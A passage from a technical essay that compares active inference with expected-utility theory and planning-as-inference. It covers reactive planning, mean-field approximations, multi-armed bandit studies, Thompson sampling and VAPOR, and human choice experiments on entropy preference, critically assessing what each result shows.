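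Da Costa and colleagues conclude that sophisticated inference will vastly outperform the standard scheme on most tasks that involve maximising reward. The theorems don't establish this, because they don't measure how much reward the standard scheme loses, which can be zero in a world without chance.

### How sophisticated inference looks ahead

When the agent can see the state, sophisticated inference scores an action by its immediate risk plus the average score of the best action that could follow:

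G(a | s) = D(q(s′ | s, a) ‖ p*(s′)) + Σ q(s′ | s, a) min G(a′ | s′),

summing over next states s′, with the minimum over next actions a′. Because the minimum is inside the sum, the agent can pick a different next action for each state it might reach, unlike a planner that compares fixed sequences.

*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to hidden states by having the agent plan over the beliefs it might later hold. The name comes from economics, where a sophisticated agent has beliefs about its own or other people's beliefs.

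In the coin problem, this agent knows that it will match the coin. B scores w + 0.69. The coin's information is counted only once because the agent has nothing left to learn after seeing the coin. A still scores 0.6w, so B's lead is 0.4w + 0.69, which now grows with the stakes.

Friston and colleagues illustrate the difference with a slot machine that works like the T-maze. Its middle arm pays nothing but reveals which of the two outer arms wins. An agent without the recursion picks the middle arm only for the information, whereas one with the recursion also expects to win on its next move.

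They say this game was designed to confound agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, but, like the maze simulation, it confounds only agents limited to fixed sequences of actions. Friston and colleagues say that, as preferences become infinitely sharp, sophisticated inference becomes a known form of reinforcement learning that plans over beliefs and maximises reward. In their view, the two methods still differ in their objective, because expected free energy makes an agent seek more information than its task requires.

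### What the recursion costs

The recursion takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures multiplies at every step. With four actions and ten results for each, there are about 10¹⁶ futures over ten steps. Friston and colleagues therefore have the agent consider only paths that are probable enough. This saves a lot of work, but it can leave out an unlikely event that matters. For example, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lowers the expected reward by 10.

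Dynamic programming reduces computation without dropping any paths. Many paths lead to the same state, so the program can work backward from the last step, calculating the best action for each state at each step once and storing it. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, it needs only 4,000 scores. In 2023, Aswin Paul and colleagues published a version of active inference that scores actions this way. The saving is much harder to get when states are hidden, because the agent needs a best action for each belief it might hold, and there can be infinitely many beliefs.

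### What kind of inference planning is

If planning is inference, there should be a standard inference problem whose answer is the best policy. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, find that none of the usual ones fits when actions have uncertain results. They compare three kinds of inference with planning. In the coin problem, where the outcome is either success or failure, these give the following values:

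| Kind of inference | What it calculates | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, equal action priors | Chance of success if actions are random | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | Probability of the likeliest single successful history | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Marginal MAP | Chance of success under the best fixed sequence | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Planning | Chance of success under the best policy | 0.6 | 1 |

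MAP also has its own flaw, which is that it can undervalue an action that has several ways to succeed. If A had three ways to succeed, each with probability 0.2, MAP would value A at 0.2 and select B. B is the right action, but MAP would select it for a bad reason, since the number of ways A can succeed is irrelevant.

In Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' framework, all four calculations look for a distribution over states and actions that maximises the same term plus an entropy, and they differ only in the entropy. Marginal inference includes all the uncertainty about states and actions, and MAP includes none. Planning includes the uncertainty about each next state given the current state and action:

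Σ H(next state | state, action), summing over steps.

Marginal MAP uses almost the same entropy, but also subtracts the information that each action carries about the current state, which in effect penalizes the agent for reacting to that state. An agent that always matches the coin incurs a penalty of 0.69 nats, which halves B's value from 1 to 0.5.

In this framework, each of the three usual kinds of inference gives a value no higher than that of the best policy, and marginal MAP comes closest. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues place MAP second and marginal inference with equal priors last, but that order doesn't always hold. For example, if an agent's only action leads to two equally likely results that both count as success, marginal inference gives the correct value of 1 and MAP gives 0.5.

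In deterministic environments, MAP and marginal MAP inference both give the same result as planning. Attias's early method, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues class as MAP, is therefore suitable for these environments. They class Toussaint and Storkey's method as exact, but say it is better described as learning than as a kind of inference, because it repeatedly adjusts the policy.

For rewards of different sizes, their planning objective is

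(1/λ) ln E[exp(λ × total reward)],

where E is the average under the policy. With λ above zero, the agent is risk-seeking, like the photographer who conditioned on an exponential success variable. As λ approaches zero, the objective becomes expected reward, and the optimal beliefs about how the world responds match the true probabilities, which Levine had to impose by hand. The problem also becomes a linear program that researchers already used for planning.

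### Tests of planning inference

Planning inference is useful in practice for problems too large for exact methods. With 20 yes-or-no variables, for example, there are over a million possible states. For such problems, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues adapted loopy belief propagation, a common approximate algorithm in which neighbouring variables exchange messages. Their version, value belief propagation, uses the planning entropy and isn't guaranteed to converge.

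The first test of the approximate planning algorithm used 5,000 random problems, each with four time steps and a reward only at the end. These were small enough to compute the exact answer for every kind of inference. The algorithm chose better actions than exact versions of the other kinds when chance played a large part, but exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better when chance played a small part. So using the right kind of inference matters most when a plan has to react to many chance events, and otherwise a more accurate calculation of the wrong kind can choose better actions.

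A second test makes reacting optional. The agent moves among six locations and needs to be at the goal on the last of seven time steps. It also has a knob, which starts at its highest setting. At that setting, the agent can jump to any location, but the right jump depends on where it is. At the lowest setting, any jump leads to the goal. Finishing at the goal is worth 1 with the knob at its highest setting and 0.33 otherwise.

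The agent starts at the goal, and its first move takes it to a random other location. Value belief propagation left the knob alone, waited, and jumped to the goal at the end for a reward of 1. An idealised version of SOGBOFA, which approximates marginal MAP, spent its first five actions turning the knob all the way down and earned 0.33. It replanned at every step, so it could have reacted, but its plans didn't take this into account. From a random location, waiting and then making a jump chosen in advance would succeed only one time in five. A perfect MAP agent averaged about 0.13.

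Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues designed that problem to expose the fault, so it doesn't show how often the fault matters. Their third test used six types of problem from a 2011 planning competition, with ten instances of each. On the four types that involved very little chance, value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing methods. Chance plays a larger part in the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, and there value belief propagation had a significant advantage over SOGBOFA. This fits the theory, but each program also uses its own approximations, so the advantage may not come entirely from the kind of inference.

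### Approximations that lose the goal

An agent can also fail because it forecasts badly, whatever kind of planning it uses. One cause is the common approximation, called mean-field, that treats the hidden states at successive moments as independent. As Gottwald and Braun derive it, the forecast for the next state is then

q(s′ | a) ∝ exp(Σ q(s) ln p(s′ | s, a)), summing over current states s.

This forecast averages the logarithms of the probabilities, when it should average the probabilities themselves. If even one possible current state rules out a next state, the logarithm of that transition's probability is minus infinity, so the forecast gives the next state a probability of zero.

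Suppose an agent is in a corridor with its goal in the third cell, and it thinks it is equally likely to be in the first or second. If it steps forward, it moves one cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. If it waits, it stays put with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips forward one cell. These are its forecasts with that current belief held fixed:

| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell (goal) |
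|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward, correct forecast | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Wait, correct forecast | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Either action, mean-field forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Stepping forward makes the agent nine times as likely to reach the goal, but the mean-field forecast is the same for both actions. It includes only the second cell, because that is the only cell the agent could reach from both possible starting points. The forecast therefore gives the agent no reason to step forward, however strong its preference for the goal. An agent that knows its current position can have the same problem when it plans further ahead, because it will be uncertain where its first move leads.

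Gottwald and Braun's mean-field agents failed even in a simple grid world. The most popular form of active inference relies on the mean-field approximation in its definition of G, so they judge it unfit for worlds where chance partly determines which state follows another. The objection doesn't apply to versions that run the model forward correctly, such as the one in Da Costa and colleagues' theorems.

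Treating successive moments as independent can also distort the score even when each forecast is correct. Da Costa and colleagues describe a formula for G that needs less computation because it scores each future moment separately and adds up the results. If a fair coin is tossed once and stays in view for ten steps, the only uncertain event is the toss, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. This formula counts that entropy ten times, for a bonus of 6.9.

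Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković's version of active inference uses the Bethe approximation, which lets each state depend on its neighbours in time. Gottwald and Braun point out that this approximation gives exact probabilities for each variable in models without loops, which include the usual active inference models. It would restore the correct forecasts in the corridor. It wouldn't by itself make the agent choose B in the coin problem, because a planner can forecast every fixed sequence correctly and still leave out the policy that reacts to the coin.

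## Repeated choices by programs and by people

In most of the problems so far, the agent knew how likely each action was to succeed. An agent that doesn't know has to learn by trying actions, which leaves fewer rounds for the action that looks best. Researchers study this conflict with the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines. An agent chooses among several options, called arms, over many rounds. Each arm gives a reward at its own unknown rate, and the agent sees only the result of the arm it chose.

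The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the expected reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best arm. If the best arm gives a reward 60% of the time and an agent spends 100 rounds on an arm that gives the same reward 50% of the time, its regret is 10 rewards.

The exact solution in Bayesian decision theory is to plan over beliefs, as the expected-utility mouse did. But *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) points out that this takes too much computation in all but the simplest problems. Programs therefore use rules that need less computation, and tests of active inference on bandits usually compare it with those rules instead of the exact solution.

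### Thompson sampling

One of the oldest of these rules is Thompson sampling, from 1933. The agent draws one possible version of the world at random from its current beliefs, then takes the best action for that version. After seeing the result, it updates its beliefs and draws again.

Suppose the person who needs answers from colleagues has a new colleague. She knows phoning him works 60% of the time, and she thinks messaging is equally likely to work 80% or 20% of the time. Under Thompson sampling, she draws one of the two messaging rates at random and messages him if it is 80%, which happens half the time. If she instead conditions on success, with equal priors on phoning and messaging, she uses the average rate for messaging, 50%, and messages him with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 45%.

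The two methods look similar at first, but they come apart as she learns:

| What she knows about messaging | Thompson sampling | Condition on success, then sample |
|---|---|---|
| It works 80% or 20% of the time | 50% | 45% |
| It works 80% of the time | 100% | 57% |
| It works 20% of the time | 0% | 25% |

The numbers are her probability of messaging. With Thompson sampling, she chooses randomly only because she is uncertain which action is best, so she stops choosing randomly once she knows. If she conditions on success instead, she will still sometimes choose the worse method as long as it has some chance of working.

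Thompson sampling still isn't the expected-utility choice, because it ignores how many rounds remain. With only one question left to ask, she should phone, because 60% is better than 50%.

### Active inference on bandits

*An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) compared active inference with two established rules, optimistic Thompson sampling and the Bayesian upper confidence bound. In optimistic Thompson sampling, a drawn payout rate cannot fall below the arm's average estimate. The Bayesian upper confidence bound scores each arm by a high percentile of the agent's beliefs about that arm's payout rate. The percentile rises from the 90th in round 10 to the 99.9th in round 1,000, so a neglected arm eventually becomes attractive again.

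All the agents learned in the same way, so only their rules for choosing differed. The active inference agent always took the arm with the lowest expected free energy and never sampled. Marković and colleagues showed that this is close to choosing the arm with the highest value of

2λ × estimated payout rate + 1 / (2n),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, plus 2 for its prior beliefs. The second term approximates the information gain about the arm's payout rate. The number λ sets how strongly the agent prefers a payout. The diner's bonus for unpredictable outcomes is missing because this model treats the result as pure chance once the payout rate is known, so ambiguity cancels it.

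The first set of problems had between 10 and 80 arms, with payout rates that never changed. The best arm paid out 55%, 60% or 70% of the time, and the others 50%. Marković and colleagues averaged 1,000 simulations for each combination of these settings. Active inference did better than the other two methods at first, but its regret later grew faster than theirs. With 10 arms, its lead lasted about 10,000 rounds.

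It fell behind because some of the agents settled permanently on a wrong arm. Marković and colleagues set λ to 0.1. Suppose the best arm pays 60% of the time but has paid only 11 times in 28 tries. A result this bad or worse happens about 2% of the time. The arm's estimated rate is then 0.4, and the formula gives it a score of 0.08 + 0.017 = 0.097. An arm that the agent knows pays 50% of the time scores 0.1, so the agent chooses it. The best arm's score can't change unless the agent tries that arm again, so the agent will probably never go back to it.

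A few such agents can account for most of the average regret. With 10 arms and a best rate of 60%, Marković and colleagues' formula for unavoidable regret gives about 620 after a million rounds, apart from a constant. Choosing at random gives a regret of 90,000. An agent that spends all million rounds on a wrong arm has a regret of 100,000, so if one agent in a hundred does this, it adds 1,000 to the average. Marković and colleagues tried gradually weakening the preference for payouts and having the agent learn λ, but neither produced the slow growth in regret they wanted.

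In the second set of problems, the best arm changed at random, on average once every 25 to 200 rounds, so an agent can't stay stuck on the wrong arm for long, and learning quickly matters more than finding the best arm eventually. When the best arm paid out 60% of the time, active inference had less regret than both rivals in every condition, although its lead shrank as the problem got harder. When all payout rates changed at each switch, its lead instead grew with difficulty. In the easiest of these problems, with 10 arms and rare changes, the upper confidence bound beat the approximate formula and tied with exact expected free energy.

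Marković and colleagues chose λ by inspecting plots of regret on the same kinds of problem, and used 0.1 for fixed payout rates and 0.5 for changing ones. This favoured active inference, because the rivals had no equivalent setting to adjust. The rising percentile also suits fixed payout rates, and they left out algorithms designed for changing bandits. Their results are good evidence that a bonus for learning helps when payout rates keep changing, but weaker evidence that this particular bonus is the best one.

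### Control as inference and the untried action

Control as inference often has no bonus for learning. O'Donoghue and colleagues use a small problem with one unknown action to show what can go wrong. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and trying it once reveals which. All the other actions give 0.999.

An expected-utility agent should try the second action immediately if it has more than three rounds. Over ten rounds, always choosing the first action earns 10. Trying the second earns 20 if it is good. If it is bad, the agent loses 2, goes back to the first action and ends with 7, so trying the second action earns 13.5 on average.

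The common form of control as inference, which O'Donoghue and colleagues take from Levine's tutorial, replaces the unknown payment with its average, which is 0. The second action then looks worse than all the others, and a softmax rarely selects it. With ten actions in total, the probability of trying it in the first round is:

| Rule | Precision of 1 | Precision of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over average reward | 4% | 0.08% |
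| Expected free energy, one round ahead | 8% | 2% |
| K-learning | 13% | 89% |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Expected utility, more than three rounds | 100% | 100% |

Thompson sampling and expected utility don't use a precision. The row for expected free energy uses the rewards as log preferences. Expected free energy helps only a little. The second action's information gain is 0.69 nats, too little to make up for an average reward that is lower by 1. An active inference agent that looks one round ahead and always takes the best-scored action would never try the second action, even with a million rounds left. It would try it if all the rewards were half as large.

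O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend K-learning as the repair. For each possible version of the world, it takes the exponential of an action's expected future reward, then averages over the versions. This resembles the calculation that made the photographer overrate the competition, but K-learning takes this average over what the agent doesn't know about the world, not over luck. The photographer knew her chances of winning, so K-learning wouldn't make her overrate the competition. Optimism about something unknown is useful because the agent can learn the truth and correct its estimate.

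O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated the average regret on this problem. The expected-utility agent has a regret of 1.5, because half the time it loses 3 by trying a bad action once. Thompson sampling has a regret of 2. If the action is bad, it also tries it once, and if the action is good, it wastes one round on average before trying it. K-learning has a regret of at most 2.2. For softmax over average reward, regret rises in proportion to the number of actions even at the best precision.

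O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that control-as-inference algorithms can perform extremely well where exploring efficiently isn't the main difficulty. But control as inference is a method for planning in a known world, and here it treats an average as if it were known to be correct.

### Inferring which action is best

In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) trace the problem to the event the agent conditions on. The success variable in control as inference is supposed to mark an action as optimal, but its probability is just an exponential of the reward. They instead use the probability, given everything the agent has seen, that the best policy would visit a particular state and take a particular action there.

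In a problem with several steps, it matters that the agent asks about both the state and the action. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor. At each step it can leave, which pays nothing, or go on at a tiny cost. The payment at the far end is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and stays the same in every attempt. The best policy is therefore either to leave at once or to go all the way.

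An agent that considers only which action is best at its current position gives each action a 50% probability at every step. If it samples from these probabilities, it nearly always leaves partway, which is wrong in both versions of the world. With 20 decisions along the corridor, it would need about a million attempts on average to reach the end. An agent that also considers how the best policy could have brought it to its current position needs two attempts on average. Once it has taken one step, it continues to the end, because the best policy would take that step only in the version with a payment of 1.

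Thompson sampling also needs two, provided the agent keeps the same draw for the whole attempt. Tarbouriech and colleagues explain why by proving that, averaged over its draws, Thompson sampling visits each state and takes each action exactly as often as their probability of optimality requires. The agent is therefore inferring what it would do if it knew how the world worked, so Thompson sampling can be called planning as inference in a stricter sense than conditioning on success can.

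The exact probabilities are usually too hard to compute, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR. It looks for the visiting probabilities λ(s, a) that maximise

Σ λ(s, a) [r(s, a) + σ(s, a) √(−2 ln λ(s, a))], summing over states and actions at every step.

Here r is the expected reward, σ is the agent's uncertainty about it, and λ is a probability, unlike in the bandit formula. When σ is zero, the bonus disappears and only the expected reward is left. Because σ is in units of reward, multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies the bonus by ten and leaves the plan unchanged. Information gain doesn't scale with the rewards, so halving them would make the active inference agent try the unknown action.

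VAPOR goes to the end of the corridor on its first attempt, as an expected-utility agent would. In a grid where only an unbroken series of right turns leads to the reward, it learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version needed about half as many frames of play to match the best performance of a standard learning program. It needed about two-thirds as many to match the same program with a fixed bonus for random actions.

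### Probability matching

People also often choose as if they were sampling, by matching probabilities. If a light comes on at the left 70% of the time and at the right 30%, a person who matches these probabilities guesses left on about 70% of rounds. She is correct 58% of the time, compared with 70% for always guessing left.

Ed Vul and colleagues proposed in 2014 that people often decide from very few mental samples because each sample takes time. If the person recalls one earlier round and guesses the same side, she matches exactly and is correct 58% of the time. If she recalls three and goes with the majority, she guesses left 78% of the time and is correct 61% of the time. That improvement may not be worth three times the effort. On this account, she takes the best action given her samples, and the randomness in her choices comes from the samples.

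This differs from Thompson sampling because she draws individual outcomes instead of possible rates. A person who drew possible rates would stop matching once she was sure that left was more common. In experiments that David Shanks and colleagues published in 2002, large proportions of people came to choose the better option nearly every time. Money, regular feedback and long practice all contributed. So matching isn't a fixed feature of human choice, and a theory that predicts it regardless of practice or stakes will predict it in cases where many people stop matching.

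### Snacks and colours

A more direct test of active inference is whether people like unpredictable outcomes. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) had 20 hungry students each make 300 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely. Each student knew that the experimenters would pick one of their choices at random and play the chosen lottery for real. In half of the choices, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

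Most students tended to prefer lotteries with more snacks. In a regression that also included expected utility and risk, the effect of entropy was positive for 16 of the 20 students, although three of the other four clearly disliked entropy. Schwartenbeck and colleagues then fitted two models to each student's choices. Both used a softmax choice rule and differed only in whether the score included the entropy of the outcome.

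Schwartenbeck and colleagues compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises adjustable parameters. In the form they used, a higher score is better. The model with entropy scored −4,680 in total and the model without it −4,957, a margin of 276. The model with entropy scored better for 15 of the 20 students, but one student accounts for 182 of the 276. The model without entropy predicted that student's choices no better than a coin toss. They based their conclusion on a method that is less sensitive to such outliers, and it also strongly favoured the model with entropy.

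The margin also depends on fitting a separate precision for each student. With one precision for everyone, the totals were −5,171 with entropy and −5,167 without, which slightly favors the utility model. Both models fit much better with individual precisions, so that comparison is fairer, but the evidence for entropy is less uniform than it appears from the total.

A bigger difficulty is that entropy in this experiment depended only on the number of snacks. All the snacks in a lottery were equally likely, so a student who simply liked longer lists would have made the same choices. A second experiment used colours instead of snacks, with nothing to win, and its 19 participants again preferred options with more colours. This makes it less likely that the snacks themselves were responsible, but it doesn't separate entropy from the number of items on the screen. Unequal probabilities would separate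 them, because a lottery with four snacks at 25% each has an entropy of 1.39 nats, while the same four at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give only 0.17.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference as keeping one's options open, but the students did not choose which snack they got. A draw determined it, just as the chef chose for the diner.

### Fitting both kinds of model to the same choices

Later studies have compared active inference with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of actions from the rewards that follow. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, reanalysed four published sets of choices, from 197, 24, 21 and 36 people. In the two-step task, each first choice leads to one of two second choices 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. The reward rate of each final option drifts, so it can be useful to check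 an option again.

Active inference fit two of the four sets better, and the models scored about equally on the other two. Around half the participants seemed to respond to information gain. However, the two models differed in how they learned as well as how they chose. The active inference agent kept a probability distribution over each payout rate, while the reinforcement learning agent kept a single estimate. Gijsen and colleagues conclude that learning with distributions contributed to the better fit. An expected-utility agent would also learn with distributions. Marković and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by giving every agent the same learning rule.

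Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, tested 25 people on 120 rounds of a task in which they collected apples for money. A safe path always gave 6 apples. A risky path gave 9.6 on average in good rounds and 2.4 in bad ones. People could give a ranger one apple to find out which kind of round it was, and they usually did. Active inference again had the better information criterion, this time compared with two basic reinforcement learning models.

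Asking the ranger doesn't distinguish active inference from expected utility, because the information is worth more than it costs. A person who asks can take the risky path in good rounds and the safe path in bad ones, for an average of

0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 6.8 apples.

Either path gives 6 without asking. The active inference model also had separate adjustable weights for reward and for two kinds of information, while the reinforcement learning models had no reward for information. The result therefore supports including a reward for information.

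People's choices were more revealing when they didn't know which kind of round it was. They then chose the two paths about equally often. Once a person has learned how each kind of round pays, the number of apples from the risky path gives about 0.32 nats of information about the round. This information is useless, because the next round is good or bad at random. Expected free energy still counts it as a benefit, so an agent that values reward and information in the standard way would take the risky path 58% of the time at a precision of 1. An agent that maximises expected apples would be indifferent, as people seemed to be. This is only a hint, because a slight dislike of risk could cancel a slight preference for information, and 25 people may be too few to reveal either.

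### Why choices rarely identify the theory

These studies face a common problem, which the bandit formula makes exact. Suppose a person chooses by softmax over the approximate score that Marković and colleagues derived. The probability of an arm is then proportional to

exp(γ [2λ × estimated rate + 1 / (2n)]).

A reinforcement learning researcher who has never heard of expected free energy might add a bonus for options the person has seldom tried:

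exp(β × estimated rate + κ / n).

The two rules are the same when β = 2γλ and κ = γ/2. For example, an active inference agent with γ = 2 and λ = 1 makes every choice with the same probabilities as a model fitted with β = 4 and κ = 1. Any positive β and κ can be matched this way, so a researcher cannot distinguish the two rules by collecting more choices.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues concede that a utility model could also include a bonus of this kind. They reply that active inference requires the bonus, while other theories have to add it. This difference matters less because active inference does not fix the size of the bonus. Researchers fit the preferences and the precision to each person's choices, so in practice they can adjust the size of the bonus relative to reward.

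The choice of rival model matters for the same reason. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability*, a brain-imaging study, fits both active inference and a basic rule that learns action values from errors in predicted reward. It notes that some other reinforcement learning models also represent uncertainty about outcomes. Outperforming the basic rule doesn't show that active inference would outperform those models. Experiments can at least distinguish seeking information from choosing more randomly. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* simulates tasks in which these two tendencies produce different behavior, and in which the goal of learning payout rates can conflict with the goal of learning the current state.

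Testing active inference against expected utility requires information that the person can't use, such as what she would learn in the last round of a bandit task. Suppose one arm is known to pay 60% of the time and she has never tried the other, whose rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An expected-utility agent that wants only payouts takes the first arm. With λ at 0.5, the first arm scores 0.6 under expected free energy and the second scores 0.5 + 0.19, so an active inference agent takes the second. If the person also takes the second, the result counts against a model that plans ahead only for payouts, but a softmax rule with a fixed bonus would predict the same choice. Expected utility could also explain her choice if she values learning for its own sake.

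A sharper test for an entropy bonus would be to offer a person either her favourite snack for certain or a coin toss between that snack and one she likes slightly less. As with the diner's surprise, an entropy bonus can make the coin toss better, but no utility function over snacks can. In the experiment with 20 students, preferring the more varied of two equally good lotteries was compatible with expected utility, because an expected-utility agent can break ties either way. Choosing the coin toss over the favourite snack would be incompatible with expected utility, unless the person also enjoyed the suspense.

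## Whether either theory contains the other

If a person chose the coin toss over her favourite snack, which would seem to refute expected utility, a supporter of the theory could say that she enjoyed the suspense and add that enjoyment to her utility function. Adjustments like this make it easy for supporters of either theory to claim the other as a special case.

Sajid and colleagues describe active inference as the sum of Bayesian decision theory and optimal Bayesian design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing the most informative experiment. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) argues more broadly that the most probable behaviour of certain physical systems, including organisms described at a coarse enough scale, minimises expected free energy (G). He also argues that economics, machine learning and psychology have each found special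 cases of this. The AI researcher Richard Ngo also argued in 2025 that active inference includes expected utility as a special case.

Jeremy Gillen replied to Ngo that the two approaches become nearly equivalent once the models are detailed. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, suggests that planning as inference may just be Bayesian decision theory in another notation. Kuhn uses the name "subsumption thesis" for the claim that active inference contains expected utility. He thinks the claim matters outside neuroscience, because economists judge policies by adding up the welfare of people whom they model as expected-utility maximisers.

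### Removing a term

Sajid and colleagues derive expected utility from expected free energy in two ways. Setting the information gain to zero leaves the expected log preference over outcomes. If they instead start from risk plus ambiguity, removing the ambiguity and the entropy of the predicted states leaves the expected log preference over states.

This shows that the two objectives share a term, which is weaker than one theory containing the other. Profit is revenue minus costs, but a firm that maximises revenue isn't a special case of a firm that maximises profit. The two firms make the same decisions only if costs don't depend on what they do. Similarly, active inference and expected utility rank plans alike when every plan offers the same information gain. When the information gains differ, expected utility still applies, but the two can rank plans differently.

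Sajid and colleagues add that active inference reduces to expected utility when the preferred distribution is a point mass, with all its probability on one outcome. Taken literally, this leaves the traveller unable to choose, because if her preferred probability of being on time is 1, the log preference for being late is minus infinity, and the tram and the bus both score infinitely badly. She can choose if she gives lateness a small probability and lets it shrink towards zero, as in the theorems of Da Costa and colleagues. But under a point mass, being a minute late is as bad as being an hour late. To keep the difference, she has to start from a distribution proportional to exp(βu) and raise β, so she needs the utility function u from the start.

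Wei notes that the physical argument assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that nobody has established whether real environments satisfy this assumption. Even if they do, the argument describes what such a system will probably do, and doesn't show that a planner with a goal should minimise G.

### Treating utilities as log probabilities

Gershman's translation sets the utility of each outcome equal to its log probability in the agent's model. He acknowledges that this looks odd, since probable outcomes can be bad. Someone born into poverty, for example, may be likely to lack basic goods. The usual defence is that, during evolution, creatures that spent much time in bad states left fewer descendants, so later generations inherited the expectation that such states are rare. According to Gershman, free energy theorists typically stipulate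 that utilities equal log probabilities.

They need an assumption like this. If the traveller uses her own forecast as her preferred distribution, risk is zero for every action and G equals the ambiguity. After a delay warning, G is 0.14 for the tram and 0.67 for the bus. She takes the tram only because its arrivals are more predictable once she knows the state of the line. A tram that was late every day would have a G of 0, so she would prefer it to both.

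Gershman expects distinctive predictions when utilities and log probabilities don't coincide, or when they do but treating planning as inference leads to different approximations or a different implementation in the brain. He points out that anyone can write utilities as log probabilities, so the formula itself isn't testable. But it is an empirical question whether the beliefs and preferences people reveal through their behaviour coincide.

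He doesn't count information seeking as distinctive of active inference, because information also has value in Bayesian decision theory when choices come in sequence. Under that theory, the clue in the maze has such value, but learning about the coin under the cup does not.

### Changing the scale

Gershman's translation also gives utility a fixed scale, which Bayesian decision theory doesn't. An expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices when all its utilities double. Doubling the traveller's log preferences squares her preferred probabilities, which become 0.997 for on time and 0.003 for late after rescaling to sum to 1. With her original preferences, she chose a train that was late one day in twenty over one that was never late. Now the never-late train has a G of 0.003 and the other has 0.099, so she chooses the never-late train.

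One ranking of gambles therefore corresponds to infinitely many preferred distributions, and these can lead to different behaviour. To turn an expected-utility agent into an active inference agent, a modeller also has to specify how many units of utility equal one nat.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, argue that active inference's derivation of G fixes the weight on information gain at 1, so nobody has to tune it. In one of several tasks they used to test this, an agent has to find the best of four slot machines, which pays 10 while the others pay 1. Inspecting a machine costs 0.5 and gives the right answer 80% of the time. With a weight of 1, the agent found the best machine in 87.3% of episodes and earned 6.27 on average. With a weight of 100, it found the best machine in 99.8% of episodes but made about 12 inspections per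 episode and earned only 3.78.

But Cooper and Velasquez put the rewards directly into G, so the effect of their weight depends on the unit of reward, which is arbitrary. If they had recorded the same rewards in hundreds, as 0.1 and 0.01 with an inspection cost of 0.005, an agent with the "untuned" weight of 1 would have behaved exactly like the one that made 12 inspections.

A weight of 1 worked reasonably well with the chosen units. A planner using it earned more in the slot machine task than one with no reward for information, when both looked only two steps ahead. In a task of inspecting eight components for faults, it diagnosed 87.9% of them correctly, compared with 73.0% for the reward-only planner, but its average reward was lower (−20.60 compared with −17.85). Where the bonus raises reward, it makes up for planning too few steps ahead. An expected-utility planner that looked ahead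 to the end of the task would earn at least as much on average as one with the bonus, because it maximises average reward.

### Utility that depends on beliefs

Cooper and Velasquez's main theorem supports the opposite claim, that Bayesian decision theory contains active inference. It concerns ρ-POMDPs, planning problems in which the agent's reward can depend on its beliefs as well as on the state of the world. They add a reward equal to the information gain of each observation, then prove that maximising total reward gives the same policy as minimising G with sophisticated inference. The proof mostly consists of changing the sign of G. Gershman similarly calls maximising information gain a special case of Bayesian decision theory, with the change in the agent's beliefs as the utility.

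The theorem covers problems in which gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged, as with a medical scan but not a biopsy. It also leaves out any information gained from the final choice. In one test problem, an agent can listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. Opening a door reveals where the tiger is, which the usual formula would count as up to 0.69 nats of information, but Cooper and Velasquez count it as zero.

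Despite these limits, Bayesian decision theory can include a reward for information if utility can depend on beliefs. In Wei's comparison of planners, standard active inference differed from the optimal planner by rewarding information gain and by planning as if it would make no further observations. Sophisticated inference removes the second difference, leaving only the reward for information.

Absorbing that reward means an agent can do better by making itself ignorant before it learns. If utility depended only on outcomes, the agent would give something up for information only if the information might lead to a better outcome. Suppose the mouse can't enter the upper arms of the maze until it has made three moves, and a lever beside the clue sends the cheese to an upper arm at random. The mouse gains 0.69 nats if it reads the clue and waits, and 1.39 if it reads the clue, pulls the lever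 and reads the clue again. It knows where the cheese is at the end in both cases, but a mouse that minimises G would give up as much as 0.69 in log preference to pull the lever.

Some other utilities over beliefs avoid this fault. Wei discusses an alternative called active sensing, which rewards the agent for being certain rather than for becoming more certain. Under that reward, pulling the lever lowers the mouse's score by 0.69 for one move and gains it nothing, so the mouse doesn't pull it.

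Allowing utility to depend on beliefs also makes expected utility theory harder to test. The theory can explain why a person refuses free information by supposing that she dislikes knowing, and why she pays for useless information by supposing that she likes it. But it predicts neither choice unless someone has measured her taste for information beforehand.

### A theorem that makes equivalence cheap

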